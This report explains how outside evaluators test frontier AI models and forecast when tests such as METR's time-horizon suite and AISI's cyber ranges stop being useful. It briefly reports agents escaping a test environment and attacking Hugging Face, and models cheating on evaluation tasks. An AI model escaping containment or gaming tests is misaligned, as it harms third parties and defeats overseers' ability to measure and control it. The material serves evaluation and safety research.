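# How third-party evaluators can keep tests of frontier AI up to date

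## Who tests frontier AI models, and the case for outside testers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build such models. Before each release, the company must decide whether the model is safe enough to sell and what restrictions to put on it. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from evaluations, or tests, which measure what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures that keep people from using the model to do harm.

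Tests of this kind have to be replaced as models improve. Problems that last year's models couldn't solve may be easy for this year's, and once every model passes a test, nobody can use it to tell which model is more dangerous. The companies build many of the new tests themselves. Whether outside testers can do so too, and fast enough to matter, depends partly on who they are and what they can contribute.

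### From a task to a decision

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the main ways evaluators test models. They put long lists of questions to a model and have software grade the answers. They give the model tools and a job with many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They ask experts to spend time trying to get dangerous help out of it, which is called red teaming. They also run studies in which people attempt a task with either the model's help or older tools such as internet search, to see how much difference the model makes. Question lists are quick and cover many topics, but AISI warns against drawing strong claims from them alone, because the format is unlike the way people use models.

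On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, its next flagship model, to SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions drawn from research and laboratory work. Human experts scored 21.6%. SecureBio left out the questions that the model declined to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored about three points lower, and results on other biology tests were mixed, so SecureBio saw no great jump in ability.

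A high score alone does not determine whether a model can be released, since a company can train a knowledgeable model to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio therefore sent the model a set of high-risk requests as well. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen for dangerous biology and block it. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

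The percentages make the repair look larger than it was, because every version already refused these requests when the classifiers were on. The change matters when somebody tricks the classifiers or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. OpenAI also decided whether to make the change. SecureBio could report its findings but had no power to hold the model back.

### The developer, the government institute and the independent evaluator

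In most practical respects the developer is the best-placed tester. Its staff have the model from the start of training, they control the computers, and they can change the model when a test goes badly. For example, OpenAI itself assessed the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company had run further evaluations and now rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. A Critical model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating meant that OpenAI had to put stronger safeguards in place before release. But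 a developer's tests of its own model are not independent. OpenAI wrote the policy, rated its own model under it and judged what counted as enough, while it had a product waiting to be released.

A government institute has no product to sell, and it can draw on colleagues with access to secret information. AISI argues that state testers can build national-security knowledge into their evaluations in a way that others cannot. Its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, partly illustrates this. The test is a simulated company network that a model must break into. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the security design. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has described how a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and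 AI agents searched for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. In principle, a state can also compel companies by law to allow testing, but so far both institutes have tested by agreement with the developers.

Independent evaluators, whether nonprofits, companies or university groups, have specialists and some freedom to decide what to look for, but no secret information or official powers. SecureBio focuses on biology. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, focuses on what models can do without supervision. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. The field is small. In KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, probably the best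 known of them, had around 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard.

A third-party evaluator is any organization that tests a developer's models and is not part of that developer. The term includes both government institutes and independent groups.

### Developing a test, running it and enforcing the result

Keeping a test up to date is different work from using it. Developing a test means choosing a danger to look for, writing tasks that would reveal it, and measuring skilled people's performance on the same tasks. Running it means getting access to the model, getting it to perform at its best, and recording what happens. Enforcing the result means imposing a consequence, such as a delay, a stronger safeguard or a fine.

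Different bodies may develop a test, run it and act on the results. SecureBio developed and ran the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI acted on them. AISI and SpecterOps developed Zero Energy, and AISI ran it. The official response was aimed at the potential victims of an attack. The NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

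An outside body can be good at one of these jobs and unable to do another. A group of virologists may write an excellent new test but have no unreleased model to try it on, and a group working inside the company may have no say in what the company does next. So evidence that outsiders can build good tests quickly is not evidence that anyone will run those tests in time or heed the results. AISI's staff are also cautious about relying too much on results, because they consider the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

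### How outside testing began

Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations. She started one on her own within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety nonprofit, and called it ARC Evals. TIME reported that the group first focused on whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and make copies of itself. In December 2023 it became independent under the name METR.

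OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, which ARC examined. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes ARC's warning at the time that no one could reliably judge the risky abilities of GPT-4 as released until ARC had tested the final version and given it extra training of its own. METR has described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots. By 2024, governments and companies were already building their plans around such tests, but METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that year that "the evals are not ready."

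By then, governments had entered the field. Britain began building its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up a counterpart inside its national standards agency. In 2024 the two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, and the American one made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. That November, the institutes ran their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert-level cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones.

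The next large change was a set of voluntary commitments to outside assessment, which AI developers made after several incidents in the summer of 2026. A group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers disclosed incidents of their own. In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and on the 12th Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. Later that month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

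The companies have begun to carry it out through embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic admitted a METR team in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed those agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

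### Four reasons for outside testers, and an objection to each

1. Outside testers do not profit from a passing result. A developer whose model fails a test has to delay its own product or spend money on repairs, and the same company decides how hard the test should be. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that letting companies grade their own homework has a poor record in many other industries. Anthropic accepts the principle, and holds that its evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill: METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. That is a weaker pull than a share of the profits, though it points the same way.

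2. Outside testers see several developers' models. A company can buy access to a rival's public product, but it will not ordinarily get the unreleased model or a version with the safeguards off. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before answering. One team could therefore examine four companies in a single exercise. Against this, each developer sees its own model far earlier and has far more computing power to test it with. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concedes the point about timing: until recently outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release.

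3. Outside testers specialise in building tests. At a developer, evaluation competes for people and computers with the making of the next product. SecureBio's virologists do little else, and they kept control of their methods while taking OpenAI's advice on how to get the best performance out of its model. Several such groups, each with its own way of looking, are also less likely to share one blind spot. The difficulty is that for some of the gravest dangers, such as weapons and attacks by hostile states, part of the knowledge needed to write a realistic test is classified, and only governments hold it. AISI can draw on that knowledge. A nonprofit usually cannot.

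4. Outside testers can change a test faster than a legislature or a standards body can. A parliament has to pass an amendment and a standards body has to bring its members to agreement, while an evaluator can simply write harder tasks. Brundage and colleagues likewise doubt that governments alone have the agility to keep standards high. AISI belongs to a government, but it does not need a vote to replace a test, and its recent record is a fair trial of the claim. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed an earlier simulated attack, on a small and weakly defended network. By 1 December, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) relates, it had built a series of harder ones. The objection is that only a state has the legal authority to make a developer take the new test or act on the result.

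Moving faster than a parliament may still not be fast enough. AISI spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the quickest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching. Even so, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that his staff had expected the test to last much longer.

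## Working out how long a test will stay useful

AISI overestimated how long Zero Energy would last. An evaluator can estimate when models will reach the maximum score on its test, and so when it will need a replacement, if it knows how hard the test is, how capable the best model is and how quickly models are improving. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and it covers only one of the ways a test can become outdated.

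### Falling behind in difficulty, in kind and in timing

A test becomes too easy when models reach its ceiling, the level of ability above which its scores no longer distinguish between models. Zero Energy is now too easy, because even a far stronger model could not score higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did. A test's headroom is the distance between the best current model's result and the ceiling.

Even a test with plenty of headroom can fall behind if it leaves out an ability or setting that has come to matter. METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents, in a list of differences from real work that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Yet the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a group. A test of one agent working alone may give no warning of what many agents do together.

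A test result comes too late when it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and METR published its time-horizon results for recent models, including Astra, on 20 November. OpenAI could not have used those results in deciding to release Astra, though they may inform later decisions. Developers sometimes cause the delay themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside evaluators. They also point out that even a timely result goes stale if the developer later changes the system.

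Harder tasks give a test more headroom, but they don't add abilities the test fails to cover or make late results arrive sooner. The calculation below covers difficulty because evaluators can extrapolate its trend.

### How METR computes a time horizon

To forecast when models will reach a test's ceiling, an evaluator has to put models and tasks on the same scale. METR uses the time that tasks take skilled humans. On this scale, a model's 50% time horizon, a measure proposed by Kwa and colleagues (2025), is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure.

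1. **Collect the tasks.** Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each stands on its own, has clear instructions, and has an answer that software can score. The version that METR published in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them.

2. **Time people on them.** METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts don't pull up as much as they would an ordinary one. This is the human baseline. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times its own checkers took.

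3. **Run the model.** METR connects the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. Then it runs the model six times on each of the real ones. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

4. **Fit a curve and find the halfway point.** Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR draws a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, through the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

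The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is one half, whatever b is. So h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a two-in-three chance on a one-hour task and a one-in-three chance on a four-hour task.

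METR repeats this for each new model and plots the horizons against release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours when METR gave it tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always completed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

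### Why the measurement stops at about 16 hours

METR can only locate the halfway point if the model fails many tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

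Time Horizon 1.1 has few long tasks. METR (2026) counted 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version, and had timed people on only five of the 31. The other 26 have estimated lengths. The hardest part of the scale, which matters most for the newest models, is therefore the least measured.

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so 16 hours is a reasonable figure for the ceiling. METR can still tell that a model is above the ceiling, but models at 20 and 60 hours might look the same.

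### The remaining life of a test

Call the best current model's horizon h, the test's ceiling C and the doubling time D. If growth is steady, the best horizon after T days will be

h × 2^(T/D)

The test runs out when this reaches C. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the test's remaining life, L:

L = D × log₂(C/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left between the best model and the ceiling. Multiplying by D turns doublings into days.

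Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes in Time Horizon 1.1. The test's ceiling of 16 hours (960 minutes) is three times as long, or about 1.58 doublings (log₂ 3). METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the test had about 141 days left when the model was released.

Two of the inputs soon changed. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the effect on recent models at up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's time horizon to 256 minutes. Other estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The table shows the test's remaining useful life in each case, and also under METR's longer trend, which goes back to 2019.

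| Doubling time | Horizon of 320 minutes | Horizon of 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 141 days | 170 days |
| 4 months (122 days) | 193 days | 233 days |
| 196 days | 311 days | 374 days |

Counted from the release of Opus 4.5, the shortest of these estimated lifetimes ends in mid-April 2026, the one based on a four-month doubling time and the uncorrected horizon ends in early June, and the longest ends in December. The test actually reached its limit in March. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

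The shortest estimate was thus two to six weeks too long, a small error for such a simple calculation. An estimate based on the long historical trend would have been off by most of a year. Part of the remaining error may arise because METR's trend uses models' release dates, whereas an outside evaluator may test an early version before release. An evaluator that wants to use its test before release should subtract the time between early testing and release from L.

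### What a higher ceiling buys, and when to start building

The obvious way to make a test last longer is to put harder tasks in it. Suppose that an evaluator doubles the ceiling:

D × log₂(2C/h) = D + D × log₂(C/h) = D + L

Doubling a test's ceiling keeps it useful for one more doubling time, however high the ceiling was before. Raising METR's ceiling from 16 hours to 32 would have kept the test useful for another 89 days on the faster trend. The next 89 days would have needed 64-hour tasks, and each attempt at a human baseline on one of those takes a professional more than a week and a half of working time. The cost of human baselines rises in proportion to the ceiling, while the test's useful life rises only with the logarithm of the ceiling.

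To last a full year, a test needs a ceiling about 17 times the best model's horizon at launch if horizons double every 89 days, or about eight times if they double every four months. A test launched alongside Claude Opus 4.5 therefore needed tasks of about 92 hours at the faster rate, or about 43 hours at the slower one.

The same formula gives the latest date for starting on a successor. Let W be the lead time, which includes designing the tasks, timing people and running the finished test on a model. Work has to start when the old test has W days left, and that is when the best horizon reaches

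C / 2^(W/D)

AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. Adding two weeks to run the test makes W about 166 days. If METR could have built a successor in that time, it would have had to start when the best model's horizon was about 4.4 hours, assuming the 89-day doubling. Opus 4.5's horizon was already longer than that when it was released.

METR took longer. In January 2026 it said it was prioritizing tests for very strong models, and the next month METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. The new suite came out on 20 November. If those ten months are a fair guide to the lead time, METR should have started when the best horizon was about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, had a horizon of about two hours, so the right time to start was within weeks of METR first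 publishing the method.

If a test stays useful for less time than its replacement takes to build, an evaluator that starts on the replacement at launch will finish it too late. It has to work on more than one version at once. For example, if each version takes ten months to build and lasts five, the evaluator must always have two successors under way.

### METR's longer suite

The new suite has restored some headroom. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The paper's full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure", referring to these abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old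 ones.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account of the results, which says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. These secondhand figures allow a rough forecast. If a work week is 40 hours and the new suite could measure horizons up to 160 hours, or a working month, models would reach its limit after two doublings, in a little over seven months. A suite published in November 2026 would then last until about June 2027, so METR would already have to be working on its successor.

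About eight months passed between the March test of Mythos Preview and the new suite. During that time, METR could tell that the best models were beyond 16 hours on its tasks, but it could not reliably measure how far beyond.

### What can break the forecast

The formula relies on two assumptions that are not quite true: that horizons grow exponentially at a steady rate, and that the evaluator knows the best model's current horizon.

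Uncertainty about a model's current time horizon affects the estimate more than any plausible disagreement about the doubling time since 2024. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The test would have had 222 days left at the low end of that range and 35 at the high end.

Human baselines add to the uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to account for variation in people's times and for people who fail. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

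Some of this error cancels out when calculating the life of a test, though, because the formula uses the ratio of the ceiling to the horizon, and both are in human time. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, C and h would both double and L would stay the same. But L will be wrong if the error affects long tasks more than short ones, which could easily happen here because METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

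Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, then rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from the easier range may be too short for longer tasks. On its own, that error would have made the early 2026 forecast underestimate how long the test would stay useful. The test stopped being useful even sooner than forecast, so another factor must have had the opposite effect.

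One possibility is that progress itself has sped up. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. Its main finding, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. If time horizons grew faster by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about nine weeks, and every test would stay useful for roughly half as long. The 3.6-month figure from METR's new suite shows no sign of that so far, but it describes public models from several companies, and Anthropic's most capable systems are internal.

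Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for correct results. A doubling time measured on coding tasks might therefore be too short for a test of, say, persuasion or laboratory planning. It could also be too long if developers find a way to train for such work.

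The choice of tasks also changes the trend. When METR went from its first suite to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two suites shared most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. So when an evaluator replaces its test, it also somewhat changes the measure it uses to forecast the next replacement.

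Finally, model capability rises in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out only two months before. A single strong release can use up a doubling's worth of headroom in a day. These jumps and the wide interval around h are good reasons to plan for the short end of the range, because an evaluator loses little by finishing a new test early but has nothing useful to run if it finishes late.

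### How long other tests have lasted

Most tests report the percentage of problems solved, and their makers have no measure of how long the problems take humans, which the formula requires. The history of these tests still gives a rough idea of how long a hard test stays useful. The table compares scores only where the models worked under similar conditions.

| Test | Launch | What happened | Time elapsed |
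|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | August 2024 | OpenAI said in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability well | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025, best score about 5% | GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% in September 2026 | 14 months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026, best horizon 320 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour ceiling in March 2026 | 2 months |
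| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle environments) | March 2026, best score about 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 | 6 months, with headroom left |

The launch score for FrontierMath comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the 98% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Between the two scores, Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected and shortened the problem set, so the questions were not exactly the same. Epoch AI has since declared this tier saturated, meaning that models score at or near the maximum.

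Whether ARC-AGI-3 is still useful depends on what the tester wants to know. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9%, which would mean that the test lasted less than six months. But as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains, Astra got that score with a harness suited to OpenAI's own system. It scored 62.7% on the neutral harness that the test's makers use for all models. The test therefore still has room to compare developers on equal terms, but almost none to measure the most that Astra can do.

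SWE-bench Verified ended differently. OpenAI's audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the problems they failed had faulty scoring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. No formula based on headroom would have predicted this, because a test can lose its value while scores still leave room for improvement.

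The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from about 0.5% to over 60% in six months also shows that a low first score is weak evidence that a test will stay useful for long. On the S-shaped curve that METR uses, models far below a test's level score close to zero for a long time, even as they improve. Scores then rise quickly once models approach the level needed for the typical task. An evaluator who waits for scores to start moving may have only a few months before the test stops being useful.

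### Academic studies of outdated models

A large share of independent AI testers are university researchers, who mostly work at the pace of academic publishing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind this leaves them. The study searched a database of academic work for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. It used an AI model to pick out, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning, and to read the full text of 4,766 of them.

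For each paper, the authors compared the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. They measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. Across the 12,668 papers they could make this comparison for, the median gap was 10.45 points and growing by about four points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

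That headline number relies heavily on estimates, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers said when the testing took place and the authors had to estimate a date for the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. Researchers who report their dates may also be more careful about choosing a current model, so the true gap could lie between the two figures. By either figure, the typical study was behind before anybody read it. The authors also lacked the means to check the extraction with a large panel of human readers, so they compared several AI models' readings of 150 papers.

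Slow publication accounts for only part of the gap. The authors found that, besides using older models, researchers often test a cheaper version when a stronger one from the same family is available, and often don't report the settings. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% reported in the full text whether it was on. Yet the authors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor or an official who reads that AI fails at some task may therefore be reading about a weak model tested with its most useful features switched off.

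Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. We can also infer little from their sample about METR, AISI or SecureBio, which test current models and sometimes unreleased ones. The sample does show that being independent doesn't keep an evaluator up to date. A researcher who pays for access to public models and then waits for a journal to publish the results will report on outdated models, even if the test itself has years of headroom.

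### The gap between test results and decisions

People who decide whether to release or restrict a model need to know what will happen when others use it. The evaluation gap is the difference between what tests can show and what these people need to know. Kalkar and colleagues, summarizing earlier work by Laura Weidinger and others, write that existing tests focus on what text models can do and cover too little of how people use them and how they affect society.

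OpenAI's internal figures give some idea of the size of the gap in one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In METR's terms, that would be a 50% horizon of less than four hours, at a time when the best models had a horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

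The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. He is right that the two measures give very different results, but they measure different things. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge, while OpenAI's staff work on systems that they know well and a newcomer would struggle with. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and has found that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. OpenAI's figures are also rising quickly: success on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March. A forecast of how long a test will stay useful remains valid for that test, however well or poorly the test reflects office work.

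For safety decisions, an evaluator can't assume that tests always overstate how dangerous models are. Breaking into a computer system often has a clear goal and a quick way to check success, much like METR's tasks, so a model's horizon on clean tasks may be a better guide to its hacking ability than its record on messy research projects. A test with a single agent can also understate what a group of agents might do.

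METR has begun to narrow the gap with tasks that call for judgment. In one, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have plenty of room to improve on tasks like these, which cover work that the older suite left out. But scoring takes longer when staff, rather than software, have to grade the answers, so the result is more likely to come after the decision.

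## Building the next test before it is needed

A new test has to be harder than the one it replaces, and its result has to help someone make a decision about a model. An evaluator that starts by writing hard tasks may end up measuring something that no decision depends on, so the procedure below starts by identifying the decision. Much of the procedure follows practices that AISI and the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, have described.

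### The procedure in seven steps

1. Choose the harm or the decision that the test must inform. AISI starts with risk modelling, which means tracing the path from an ability, such as writing certain kinds of code, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The path settles much of the design. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the test should use requests that a beginner would write, and AISI suggests taking them from recordings of real beginners using a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes another way in: experts name the skill that holds would-be attackers back, such as laboratory technique, and the evaluator tests whether a model can supply it.

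2. Forecast the ability expected at the next releases. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* An evaluator planning a test to last a year would have aimed at 2.8 times the best current horizon on the earlier estimate and 5.9 times on the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. When estimates move this much within months, it is safer to aim well past the central forecast.

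3. Write tasks above that level, and enough of them. AISI's cyber suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. That is weaker evidence than it looks. A model able to solve only 61% of such tasks would still get six out of six about one time in 20, since 0.61⁶ is roughly 0.05. A perfect score on 30 tasks would, by the same reasoning, rule out any success rate below about 90%.

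4. Obtain human baselines. The evaluator has to decide who the people are, whether they may use the internet, how long they get and how to make sure they try. AISI uses experts or non-experts depending on the danger in question. In its cyber suite it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

5. Keep the items held out. A held-out test is one whose items the evaluator keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The evaluator also needs separate practice tasks for adjusting the model's tools and instructions, because adjusting them on the scored tasks inflates the result. Secrecy is hard to maintain for long. Whenever the model runs on the developer's computers, the tasks pass through them too.

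6. Pilot the test on the newest model available. A pilot can expose mistakes in the set-up and show how much headroom there is. Running the same models on the old test and the new one also shows how the two sets of scores correspond. AISI made such a comparison between an existing cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into, and a new one, with seven models and 122 runs. It appears to have had no such warning with Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it", and the router fault that gave the models a head start had slipped past AISI's own review, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September, so a trial run on a half-finished network might have revealed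 both problems. Outsiders can pilot only on models they can get, though, and often those are the ones already on sale.

7. Set in advance the result at which the test is retired. An evaluator might decide to stop comparing the best models on a test once one of them passes 80% of the hardest tasks, and treat 30% as a sign that the successor should be nearly ready. The exact figures matter less than fixing them early. AISI aims to define beforehand which results would put a model over a danger threshold, but a retirement rule does a different job, since a test can run out before or after any model becomes dangerous.

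Without a rule for retiring tests, evaluators have a reason to keep using an old test, because switching breaks the trend line. AISI allows models 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, for each task in its cyber suite. It says that without this cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. AISI allows up to 40 times as many tokens on its ranges. A capped test is fine for following a trend but a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

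A retired test can still be useful for weaker models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. A cyber range that no longer separates the best models can still show when a freely available model reaches a level that caused concern half a year before. For a government preparing its hospitals and power companies for cyberattacks, that date may matter as much as the original result.

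### What human baselines cost

Suppose an evaluator wants ten tasks of 32 hours each and has three people attempt every task. The baselines take

10 × 32 × 3 = 960 expert hours

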